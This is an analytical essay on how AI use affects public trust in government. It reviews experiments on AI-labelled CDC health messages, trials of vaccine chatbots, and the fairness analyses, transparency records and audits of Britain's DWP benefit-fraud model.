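Privacy design can protect people even if it doesn't reassure them. Balakrishnan had stressed that TraceTogether kept encrypted data on the user's device and deleted it after 25 days. But the police could order someone to hand over the device, and the government's server held the registration details needed to decode the contacts stored on the device. With a decentralized app, the server would have had no names to match to the codes, so the police would have learned much less when the promise failed.

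## AI-written health messages from agencies that the public is divided over

Health agencies need people to believe their advice, and AI can now write much of it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency in the United States, is a useful case because trust in it has fallen sharply twice since 2019, first among Republicans and then among Democrats. The same CDC vaccine message now reaches a very different group of doubters than it did two years ago.

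### How each party lost trust in the CDC

The share of Republicans who told Gallup that the CDC was doing an excellent or good job fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021, according to *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026). In 2020, 90% of Republicans still trusted the agency on the coronavirus, according to the health policy research organisation KFF.

Democrats continued to trust the CDC until Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 and appointed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former anti-vaccine activist, as health secretary. Kennedy overhauled the agency's leadership and narrowed its routine vaccine recommendations.

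Three series of polls cover the change. The first is Gallup's, and its figures below come from Adkins and, for 2025, from Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (2025). The second is from *One Year In* (2026), by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. The third combines KFF (2026) with figures from an earlier KFF poll that WYDaily (2025) reported.

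| Question | Fieldwork | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: the CDC is doing an excellent or good job | 2024 | 65% | 19% | +46 |
| | September 2025 | 34% | 29% | +5 |
| | September 2026 | 20% | 32% | −12 |
| Harvard: trust the CDC's health recommendations | March 2025 | 92% | 63% | +29 |
| | March–April 2026 | 34% | 67% | −33 |
| KFF: trust the CDC for vaccine information | September 2023 | 88% | 40% | +48 |
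| | April 2025 | 70% | 51% | +19 |
| | January 2026 | 55% | 43% | +12 |

The parties did not simply swap places. In KFF's polls, Democrats' trust fell by 33 points between 2023 and 2026, while Republicans' rose by 11 and then lost most of the gain. As with the FBI, opinions moved in the direction of the president's party, but the CDC lost far more friends than it gained. (Gallup asked only about 600 people about the CDC in 2026, so the 12-point Republican lead has a margin of error of nearly 10 points.)

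The Harvard and KFF polls, taken about two months apart in early 2026, differ on which party trusts the CDC more. The wording of their questions probably explains much of the difference. A Republican who likes the new dietary guidelines can trust the CDC's recommendations in general but doubt what it publishes about vaccines. Democrats who object to the recommendations Kennedy changed may still believe information from the agency's scientists. By July 2026, KFF found similar levels of trust in the CDC in both parties.

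KFF found in 2026 that few adults trusted health advice from AI chatbots, although 32% had asked for it in the past year and most of those users trusted the answers. A CDC message labeled as AI-written therefore combines two sources that many people don't trust.

### Separating the text from the label

People could object to AI-written health messages because the messages are worse or because they dislike AI writing them. Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied both who wrote a message and who it was said to come from to separate these reasons in *Working with AI to persuade*.

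The researchers first had GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, write messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. Only about a quarter of the 92 messages were usable without editing. One warned readers about rubella. They picked ten of the good ones and compared them with ten messages the CDC had published.

In the main experiment, 1,496 American workers on Mechanical Turk each read one message that was labeled as coming from the CDC, doctors or AI, or had no label. The experiment probably took place in the second half of 2021, since some CDC messages dealt with the emerging Delta variant. The table shows how strong people found the argument, on a scale from 1 to 5.

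| Stated source | CDC's text | GPT-3's text | GPT-3's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 3.93 | +0.33 |
| CDC | 3.82 | 3.81 | −0.01 |
| Doctors | 3.70 | 3.79 | +0.09 |
| AI | 3.63 | 3.60 | −0.03 |

In the study by Karinshak and colleagues, people clearly preferred GPT-3's messages only when the messages had no label. The preference disappeared when messages were labelled as coming from AI or from the CDC. The researchers' conclusion that people preferred AI-written messages except when the label said AI therefore overstates GPT-3's advantage. The comparison also favoured GPT-3 because the researchers had already discarded its failures.

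The label effect is more consistent. Changing the label from "CDC" to "AI" lowered the rating by 0.19 points for the CDC's text and 0.21 for GPT-3's, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each case. Compared with no label, though, an AI label lowered the rating only for GPT-3's text, by 0.33 points.

The researchers attribute the penalty to low trust in AI, because they found that AI-labelled messages scored highest after adjusting for trust in the stated source. But average trust was 3.77 for the CDC and 3.10 for AI, so the adjustment matches people who trust the CDC slightly less than average with people who trust AI unusually highly, such as those who gave either source 3.6. People with unusually high trust in AI would be expected to like AI-labelled messages.

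Several later experiments help check these results. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) also varied the label independently of whether a human or AI wrote the text. Human-written health information scored 4.01 out of 5 for trust when labeled as human-written and 3.76 when labeled as AI-written. Text by a language model scored 3.87 when labeled as AI-written, slightly more than the human text with the same label.

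Leung, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, showed 50 adverts to 614 Australians aged 16 to 25 between 2 and 19 September 2024. Half were official adverts from health agencies, and half were AI-generated adverts that the researchers had refined with young people's help. The AI adverts did slightly better on four of five measures.

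For *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults the same four real CDC posts in December 2024, on topics such as antibiotics and hearing loss. They told some participants that AI had generated or edited the posts, and those participants rated the posts 0.18 points less credible on a seven-point scale.

Because the scales differ, the next table gives approximate effects in standard deviations.

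| Experiment | AI text instead of human text | AI label instead of a human label, an agency's name or no label |
|---|---|---|
| Karinshak and colleagues | +0.3 with no label, about 0 with the CDC's name | −0.2 (instead of the CDC) |
| *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* | +0.2 (both labelled AI) | −0.5 (instead of a human, on human text) |
| Leung and colleagues | +0.05 to +0.1 | −0.1 (instead of an agency, not significant) |
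| Long and colleagues | Not tested | −0.2 (instead of no AI label) |

On this evidence, people receive good AI text at least as well as human text, but labeling it as AI-written usually makes their response somewhat worse. The first finding is less certain than the second, because researchers select and polish the AI messages before testing them. An agency that published everything its model wrote would get worse results.

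Lower ratings might not matter if the message still persuades people. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labeling the author as an AI model or a human expert, or leaving out the label, made no significant difference. However, most people don't have strong feelings about paying student athletes, and a parent deciding about a vaccine may care more about the source.

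Long and colleagues report that people who saw an AI label knew 17% less of the content, but they seem to have misread their own regression. The coefficient of −0.19 is in log-odds, so the odds of a correct answer were 17% lower (e^−0.19 ≈ 0.83). Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly. Cutting the odds by 17% from that level gives about 76%, a loss of roughly a quarter of a question out of eight.

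### Whether the agency's name changes the penalty

Most of these experiments can't show whether an AI label does more harm when people distrust the agency. Karinshak and colleagues, for example, presented messages as coming from either AI or the CDC, but in practice the CDC would publish AI-written messages itself.

Leung and colleagues came closer by varying both. They labelled adverts "Made with AI", "Made by the World Health Organization (WHO)", with a combination of the two, or not at all. Mentioning AI lowered the adverts' convincingness by 0.13 points out of 7 without the WHO's name and by 0.06 with it. The researchers had expected the WHO's endorsement to reduce the penalty, and the estimated penalty was smaller with it, but each estimate has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. The study could easily have missed a real reduction, or even a penalty as large as the American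 ones.

No study seems to have tested how the agency, the AI label and the reader's party interact. Karinshak and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans only in an earlier experiment without labels, where Democrats rated both kinds of vaccine message more highly than Republicans did. In the policy-message experiment, which named no agency, labels made no difference in either party. So nobody knows whether Democrats who distrust Kennedy's CDC mind its use of AI more than Republicans who trust it do.

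The collapse in Democrats' trust in the CDC offers an unusual chance to test whether distrust amplifies the AI penalty or substitutes for it. Long and colleagues ran their experiment a month before Trump's return, when nearly all Democrats still trusted the agency. If a repeat found that the AI penalty had grown more among Democrats than among Republicans, that would be evidence of amplification. A smaller penalty would suggest substitution. Most Democrats who distrust the CDC today trusted it in 2024, so the usual background differences between trusting and distrusting people would matter much less.

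### Chatbots and vaccine hesitancy

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to a parent's particular worry. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes chatbots more persuasive. Between March and April 2025, they recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children, as far as the parents knew, had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer.

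Some parents spent at least three minutes talking to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which knew their main reason for not vaccinating. Others spent at least three minutes reading material from their national health authority, and a control group got nothing. The effects on parents' stated intention to vaccinate, in standard deviations, were:

| | Immediately | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 | 0.17 |
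| Chatbot with its usual style | 0.48 | No detectable effect |
| Chatbot limited to short replies | 0.33 | No detectable effect |

None of them led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated. The chatbots may have done slightly worse than the table shows, because 72 parents in the two chatbot groups opened the survey but left without giving an intention, compared with 9 in the group that read government material. The researchers filled in the missing answers statistically, which works only if the parents who left resemble those who stayed in ways the survey measured.

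Other trials have been more encouraging. Sehgal and colleagues cite an American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot did better than a CDC brochure, though parents spent much longer with the chatbot and stated their vaccination intentions in the same session. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a Chinese trial of 2,671 parents, run between January and May 2024. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents with access to a chatbot had got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those without. In Argentina, a government chatbot increased vaccine uptake nearly twice as much as a one-way reminder, according to *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*.

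The chatbots seem to do best when compared with weak alternatives. The Chinese control group received only the usual care, and the Argentine one a simple reminder. It is harder for a chatbot to outperform a good official leaflet. *Digital innovations in vaccination communication*, a German review, describes a meta-analysis of five chatbot trials that found no significant effect on intentions to vaccinate, but only one of those chatbots used generative AI.

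None of these trials appears to have varied the agency's name on the chatbot, so they can't show whether "CDC" would have helped or hurt. The best indirect evidence is from a trial about bowel cancer screening by some of the same researchers, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025). It compared a chatbot, a single AI-written message and expert material, and estimated how the effect of each on people's intention to get screened depended on their trust in the CDC:

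| | Change in effect with trust in the CDC |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | −5.46 |
| Single AI message | +1.39 |
| Expert material | +1.81 |

Only the chatbot's figure is statistically significant. If expert material counts as the human version, b3 is about −7.3 for the chatbot (−5.46 − 1.81) and only −0.4 for the single AI message. The chatbot result is substitution, since people who distrusted the CDC gained relatively more from it, while the single message is close to transfer. If AI authorship itself appealed to distrustful people, both the chatbot and the single message should have shown substitution, so these people may have liked being able to ask the chatbot questions and argue with it.

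The pattern may also have more mundane explanations. People who trust the CDC may already have intended to get screened, which would have left the chatbot little room to persuade them. The chatbot's effect was also smaller among people who trusted their own doctor, so the pattern may have little to do with government. In the later HPV trial, the effects did not differ significantly by parents' prior beliefs, although the researchers had asked about trust in public health institutions.

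### False answers and false citations

The WHO has put its name on chatbots since the pandemic. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) reports a survey about an early one called Florence. Respondents who found it competent tended to see the WHO as more committed to dialogue with the public, and those who saw the WHO that way were more willing to get vaccinated. This could mean that a good chatbot improves an agency's reputation, or that people who already like the WHO rate its chatbot more favorably.

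Florence's successor, SARAH, arrived in April 2024 and used generative AI. It soon invented names and addresses of clinics in San Francisco, and it described an Alzheimer's drug as still in trials when American regulators had approved it the year before. The WHO had warned users that the answers might not always be accurate, which protected it from a charge of concealment but didn't help people find a clinic.

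The American government had a more serious failure in May 2025, when a commission chaired by Kennedy published a report on chronic illness in children. A week later, the news site NOTUS found that several of the studies it cited did not exist. Journalists also found that some references contained traces that OpenAI's software leaves, which suggests that somebody had used it to compile them. The White House attributed the errors to formatting problems. The health department corrected the references and said the substance of the report had not changed. Officials did not confirm that anyone had used AI.

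It is hard to tell how much this affected trust. The report came between the Harvard poll's two waves, but so did new vaccine recommendations, budget cuts and a change of leadership at the CDC. Republicans' trust in the CDC was slightly higher in the second wave, so they at least don't seem to have held the false citations against it. But the CDC did not publish the report, and many people may never have heard of it.

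KFF took a more direct approach in January 2026, when it asked people who had heard about the new childhood vaccine schedule how the schedule had affected their trust in federal health agencies. Of this group, 80% of the Democrats said it had made them less trusting, while about half of the Republicans said it had made no difference. A question like this about the false citations might have shown a similar split, with the strongest reaction from people who already distrusted Kennedy.

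### Labelling AI's work or hiding it

The experiment by Long and colleagues also tested what happens when an agency hides its use of AI and gets caught. One group saw the CDC's posts without mention of AI. The researchers then told the group that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI to write posts like these and had chosen not to say so.

This lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. An AI label from the start had lowered it by only 0.01. So the label damaged the message and left the agency's reputation intact, while the revelation damaged the agency. (People had already rated the posts by then, so the experiment can't show whether the news would have changed their minds about the content.)

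An agency could treat this as a gamble. The label costs about 0.22 standard deviations of message credibility (0.18 ÷ 0.83), and exposure costs about 0.36 standard deviations of trustworthiness (0.51 ÷ 1.43). If the agency cared equally about both, hiding would pay as long as the chance of exposure was below

0.22 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 61%

But an agency should care more about its trustworthiness than about the credibility of a single post. The label makes one post less credible, whereas a loss of trust could affect everything the agency publishes, including warnings its own staff wrote. News of the concealment would also reach people who never saw the posts. If trustworthiness is worth five times as much as the credibility of a post, the break-even chance falls to about 12%.

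The 0.51-point drop may also overstate the danger of AI in particular, because participants learned both that the CDC had used AI and that it had concealed this. They might have reacted as badly to learning that the CDC had secretly hired an advertising firm. Participants also started with a high opinion of the CDC, rating it 5.5 out of 7. Democrats now trust the CDC less, so a scandal might lower their ratings less, even if it made them angrier.

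Long and colleagues acknowledge that concealing the use of AI works well when it goes undetected, since people can't object to AI they don't know about. But their acceptance is little evidence that the message deserves it. A label doesn't guarantee quality either. The children's health report cited studies that did not exist, and an official who looked them up would have served readers better than a label.

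A label that describes what staff did might reduce credibility less than a bare mention of AI. Long and colleagues cite research on news headlines by Altay and Gilardi, who found that readers assume "AI-generated" means fully automated, and that the penalty disappeared when readers learned that AI had played only a limited part. The CDC experiment tried a shorter version of this by describing some posts as "edited" instead of "generated" by AI, but it didn't help. Credibility fell by 0.20 points for "edited" and 0.16 for "generated". Adding a sentence that names the person who checked the post might work better, although it could take up much of a short social media post.

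## Disclosure and audit: Britain's benefit-fraud models and experiments on transparency

A label on a health post discloses only that AI wrote it, but an agency that uses a model to look for benefit fraud has much more to disclose, including how often the model is wrong and about whom. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used such a model since 2021. It at first refused to explain how the model worked, and has since released information in stages, mostly under pressure from campaigners and MPs.

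### What the advances model flags and what staff decide

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. Meanwhile they can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Within 18 months of letting people apply for advances online, DWP had a suspected 100,000 fraudulent requests worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

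The model was one of several new controls. DWP trained it on past claims and fraud referrals to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. DWP has also piloted similar models for undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing costs, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.

The model sends high-risk requests for advances to an official, who reviews the claim and decides. It cannot refuse an advance itself. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes an unusual safeguard. Officials see no risk score and don't know whether the model picked the case, because DWP mixes in other requests as a control group. Dutch benefits officials, by contrast, knew that the system had rated a family risky, which may have made them more inclined to find something wrong.

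The safeguard also means that an official who doesn't know a model raised the suspicion can't tell the claimant that it did or explain why. Claimants can appeal against a refusal in the usual way, but they have no separate process for challenging the model.

For most honest claimants, a flag does little harm. Half of the claimants whom the model flagged and an official then approved got their money within a day, while unflagged requests were typically paid the same day. Before the model was introduced, everyone had to attend an appointment to get an advance. But the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and people ask for advances because they have run out of money.

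### A fairness analysis released in stages

In June 2023 a minister declined to publish details of the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) benefit-fraud algorithms because fraudsters might use them (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2023). In late 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an 11-page internal analysis. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although DWP saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

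A fuller assessment followed in July 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups on two measures for the year to March 2025: how likely the model was to refer a request to an official, and how likely a referral was to be correct, meaning that the official refused the advance. A figure of 2 means twice as likely as in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
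|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for people aged 66 and over is striking, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. The results for people aged 55 to 65 matter more. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct.

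Whether the model is unfair to foreigners depends on the measure. Officials refused about the same share of flagged requests from non-UK and UK nationals, so a flag meant the same for both. But Amsterdam, when it tested its own fraud model, chose to compare how many of *all* applicants in each group the model wrongly flagged. That ratio can be estimated from DWP's figures as

R × (1 − Cp) ÷ (1 − p)

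where R is the referral figure, C is the correct-referral figure and p is the share of referrals that are correct in the comparison group. DWP doesn't publish p, but since C is below 1 for non-UK nationals, the result can't be lower than R. By Amsterdam's measure, then, the model was at least 2.27 times as hard on non-UK nationals as on UK nationals.

DWP's own test of fairness is weak. It compares a group's referral rate, and the share of those referrals that are correct, with those of a reference group, and DWP treats a disparity as a good sign if both ratios are on the same side of 1. DWP was therefore satisfied with the results for couples, even though the model referred them nearly as often as single people (0.83) and those referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct (0.24). That mismatch is much bigger than the one for people aged 45 to 54, which DWP thought needed attention.

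Also, "correct" only means that an official agreed with the model. If officials are stricter with foreigners, their refusals will make the model look more accurate about foreigners than it is. The Dutch check results had the same weakness.

DWP could not test for bias by race, sex or most other characteristics that equality law protects. It runs such tests only when at least 70% of claimants have answered its optional equality questions, and too few of those it flagged had. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have created systems "untestable for discrimination". The gap may not be deliberate, but DWP can check people's incomes and rents, so it could presumably also survey a sample of the people it flags.

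DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about unfair treatment, but admitted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, lists a DWP letter about the model's effectiveness, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The letter is dated 10 July 2026, but the committee published it only on 3 September.

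### What Parliament and the auditors found

The committee's most informative document is a December 2025 letter from the department's most senior official, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025). In it, Schofield disclosed that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then refused. That is about 2,300 refusals a year, in a system that paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25.

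DWP says the model contributed to more than halving advances fraud, but Schofield's letter gives little support for crediting it with much of the fall. He attributed a considerably larger reduction to the department's controls overall, and said DWP had no programme of random checks to measure exactly how many requests were fraudulent. The fraud estimates are also imprecise, at £20–85 million for 2021–22 and £0–60 million for 2024–25, so the true figure might hardly have changed.

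The department's other main claim is that the model is about three times better than chance. Officials confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in flagged requests as in a random sample. Most flagged requests can still be legitimate if fraud is uncommon overall. If £60 million of the £800 million paid in advances was lost to fraud and error, the rate was 7.5%, and roughly 22% of flagged requests would be fraudulent, leaving nearly four in five legitimate. This is a rough estimate because it uses amounts of money instead of numbers of requests. But £60 million is DWP's highest figure, and with less fraud, an even larger share of flagged requests would be legitimate.

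DWP would not tell Trendall's publication whether the model has saved more than it cost. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the committee, said that "without the public’s trust, government is doomed to fail in this area". His claim is untested for this model, which has run for five years without anyone measuring whether claimants trust it.

*DWP's approach to innovation* (2026), by the National Audit Office, which audits departments for Parliament, looked more broadly at how DWP tries out new ideas. It found that the department was running valuable experiments, from jobcentres to child maintenance, but should apply good practice more consistently. This reflects well on DWP's management but does not show that its fraud models are fair.

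### A live test on Universal Credit reviews

DWP is now trying AI in Targeted Case Reviews, in which officials check whether existing Universal Credit claims are still correct. The stakes are higher because a mistake could affect a household's main income, not just the timing of a loan.

The reviews also far outnumber the advances model's refusals and save far more money. Officials had carried out 1.15 million reviews since August 2022 and saved £581 million, about £505 per review, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of the committee's February 2026 report. The department already used automation and data matching to choose claims for review, and expected to find something wrong in about 30% of them, according to *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, from the Child Poverty Action Group.

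In November 2026 DWP told MPs about a limited live test of an AI model to help select claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department said staff would make all decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

A more accurate model could spare many people a stressful review. At a 30% success rate, officials have to review 333 claims to find 100 incorrect ones, so they also review 233 correct ones. If AI raised the rate to a hypothetical 45%, they would need only 222 reviews, including 122 of correct claims. But the total number of reviews falls only if DWP stops once it has found the same number of errors. The department might instead do just as many reviews and find more errors. The extra accuracy could also come from concentrating reviews on groups that the model already over-selects.

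A few weeks earlier, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and how the results differed by protected characteristic. The minister Lilian Greenwood replied on 22 October that DWP did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is probably accurate, since both models send cases to officials for review rather than for fraud investigation. But a reader who knew nothing else would reasonably conclude that DWP had no such models. The answer also left out the figures by age that the department had published 15 months earlier.

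Claimants' advisers have had similar trouble with the reviews. In *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, a discussion on the advice forum rightsnet, one adviser describes a request for DWP's data protection assessments. The department had blacked out an entire section of one document, and for the same section of another it gave only the sentence in the discussion's title.

### Britain's algorithmic transparency records

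Britain's counterpart to the Dutch algorithm register is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe their tools. The government introduced it in 2021, but public bodies published very few records until after publication became mandatory for departments in 2024. According to Trendall, there were 125 records by April 2026, including 12 from DWP, and all but nine had appeared since the start of 2025.

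It is hard to say how complete the records are without a count of the tools. The requirement comes from government guidance, not law.

DWP published its record for the advances model on 16 December 2025, more than four years after it began using the model. The department withheld 17 fields, citing the exemption in freedom of information law for material that could hamper crime prevention. The withheld fields include how often DWP uses the model, where the training data came from and how staff cleaned it. DWP also withheld the model's name, although it appears at the top of the record and again a few fields earlier.

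Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A fraudster who knew that DWP never checked requests from a certain kind of address would use such an address. The number of records DWP trained the model on seems harder to exploit.

The secrecy is also incomplete. DWP withholds how often the model flags people, but its fairness assessment shows that people aged 66 and over were 49.24 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44. Since no more than 100% of the older group can be flagged, the model flagged at most about 2% of the younger group (100 ÷ 49.24), and under 6% of people aged 55 to 65. These low rates are reassuring, and DWP could have reported that they were low.

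Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework". People who are refused information under freedom of information law can complain to a regulator, but they can't do so when a field is withheld from a transparency record. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against such systems, says the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

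### The exam algorithm that was published and withdrawn

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, was much more open about its method in 2020, but this openness did not help. The pandemic had closed schools and cancelled exams, so teachers estimated each pupil's A-level grades (the results that decide university places) and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual then used an algorithm with fixed statistical rules to stop grades from rising too much.

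The algorithm calculated how many of each grade a school should get from the school's recent results and its current pupils' earlier exam results, then gave out the grades in rank order. If a class of 20 was due 10% A*s, the top two pupils got them and the third could not, however good she was. For very small classes, Ofqual relied on teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. This helped private schools, which have more small classes.

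Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on its grading algorithm on results day, 13 August 2020. The algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of teachers' grades. Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm and used the teachers' grades instead.

Publishing the method probably made the protests better informed, since critics could explain within hours why small classes did well. But pupils could feel wronged without reading the 300 pages. Each had a teacher's estimate to compare with the result, and hundreds of thousands got their results on the same morning. A claimant whose advance arrives a day late has no such comparison and doesn't know that a model was involved. This may explain better than any difference in quality why the grading algorithm was dropped after four days while the benefits model has been in use for five years.

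Teachers' grades, which the pupils preferred, were not obviously fairer either. They raised the share of top grades (A* or A) in England from about 25% the year before to about 38%, which disadvantaged applicants from other years competing for the same university places. Ofqual had analysed its own process and found no evidence that it introduced bias, but this did little to persuade a pupil who had just lost a place at medical school.

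### Access, explanation and reassurance

Experiments can separate kinds of transparency that occur together in practice. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) compared access (the algorithm is open to inspection) with explanation (the reasons for a decision are given). He tested both in two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The study was already online in 2022, so he almost certainly collected the data before ChatGPT came out.

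Explanation increased trust more than access did, and some of that increase extended to the official who made the decision. But the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios. One plausible reason is that officials have little discretion over visas and a lot over suspected fraud. In a fraud case, a reason for suspicion may sound more like an accusation than an explanation.

If explaining decisions helps most, Britain has been working on the less useful kind of transparency. The fairness assessment and the transparency record are for outsiders who want to inspect the model, and they don't explain why an individual claim was refused.

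General reassurance seems to do even less. In two survey experiments published in 2023, Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues told people about measures to make government AI ethical, such as human oversight, limits on data collection and checks for discrimination. The information had little or no effect on trust in the projects or support for them. People's existing attitudes, including their trust in government, predicted their answers much better. DWP's promise that a human always decides is this kind of reassurance, so it probably persuades few people who don't already trust the department.

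People may also value transparency even if hearing about it doesn't change their views. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, König and colleagues measured what Germans would give up for it. Respondents made ten choices, each time picking one of two algorithms or neither. The algorithms differed in how many burglaries they predicted, how much they cost, whether the people affected had a say in the design, and who could see how they worked.

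The first study had about 600 respondents and covered only burglary. The second also covered skin cancer and appears to be the same survey as Wenzelburger and colleagues' experiment on police algorithms. If so, it took place before October 2021.

In the first study, transparency was worth as much to respondents as 4.5 extra percentage points of detection. In the second, it was worth about 4 points for algorithms that detected 5–15% of cases and more than 6 points for those that detected 85–95%. König and colleagues conclude that people will give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness and are unlikely to demand accountable algorithms.

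I think this understates the effect of transparency, because going from 5% to 9.5% nearly doubles the number of burglaries that police can anticipate, and going from 85% to 91% reduces missed cancers from 15 in 100 to 9. In the statistical model, each point of detection added about 0.15 to an algorithm's score, so transparency added about 0.68 (4.5 × 0.15). For two otherwise identical algorithms, the odds of choosing the transparent one are therefore about 2 to 1 (e^0.68 ≈ 2).

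Whether effectiveness or transparency looks more important depends on the range of effectiveness the researchers chose. Across that range, 10 points of detection added 1.5, more than transparency did. If the algorithms had differed by only 3 points, transparency would have looked more important.

### Internal and independent audits

DWP's fairness assessment is an internal audit, because the department chose the measures, ran the analysis and judged the results. A body that the agency doesn't control carries out an independent audit. The distinction seems like it should matter to someone who distrusts the agency.

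The German respondents in the first of König and colleagues' studies valued transparency about equally whether the police themselves understood the algorithm or independent experts had tested it thoroughly. However, the description gave experts who work for the government as an example of independent experts, so a suspicious respondent had little reason to see a difference.

Independence should matter because a pass is informative only if the auditor would fail a bad system. Suppose an auditor passes 95% of fair models and a share u of unfair ones. Someone who starts with a belief s that the model is fair should, after a pass, believe it with probability

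0.95s ÷ (0.95s + u(1 − s))

With invented values for s and u:

| Initial belief that the model is fair | After a pass from a lenient auditor (u = 90%) | After a pass from a strict auditor (u = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (distrusts the agency) | 21% | 44% |
| 70% (trusts the agency) | 71% | 88% |

The distrusting person gains 24 points from a strict auditor, while the trusting person gains 18. But u is also a matter of opinion. Someone who thinks government bodies protect one another will regard every official auditor as lenient and stay at 21%.

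A British case shows how hard it can be to prove strictness. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, looked into whether the advances model discriminated by nationality. It closed the case in August 2026, satisfied with the safeguards. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) explains that DWP had shown IMA staff classified material that assured them the model did not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor.

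This is better than no outside check, since the IMA saw things that DWP won't publish. But the public has to take the IMA's conclusion on trust, and the IMA also drew on DWP's own fairness assessment and transparency record. Leaving out nationality also doesn't explain why the model flagged foreigners more than twice as often. Other facts about a claim can be related to nationality, as the age of a citizen service number was in the Netherlands. An EU citizen who was suspicious of DWP in July would have had little new evidence in September.

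No study seems to show that an audit changes distrustful people's minds. Research on government AI is limited. Only 21 of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were about public administration. The experiments on transparency report mainly average effects, and none of their main results compares supporters of different parties. Kleizen and colleagues found that trust in government predicted support, but this doesn't establish whether reassurance works better or worse on people who distrust government.

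The German data might already contain part of the answer. If the two studies used the same respondents, researchers could link people's trust in state institutions to their choices between audited and unaudited algorithms, and check whether distrusting people were willing to give up more detection for independent testing. This would show only how much people want an audit. To find out whether an audit changes their minds, an experiment would have to show people an audit's result, vary who did the audit and whether the system passed, and include a version in which officials do the work without AI.

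A Chinese experiment published in 2025 examined accountability. Each of its 978 participants read three versions of a story in which AI calculates a welfare payment and staff confirm it. The researchers varied who had to answer for mistakes (the AI, its developers or the staff who used it) and who held them to account (political leaders, experts or citizens). Participants rated their trust, their acceptance and the fairness of the arrangement on seven-point scales.

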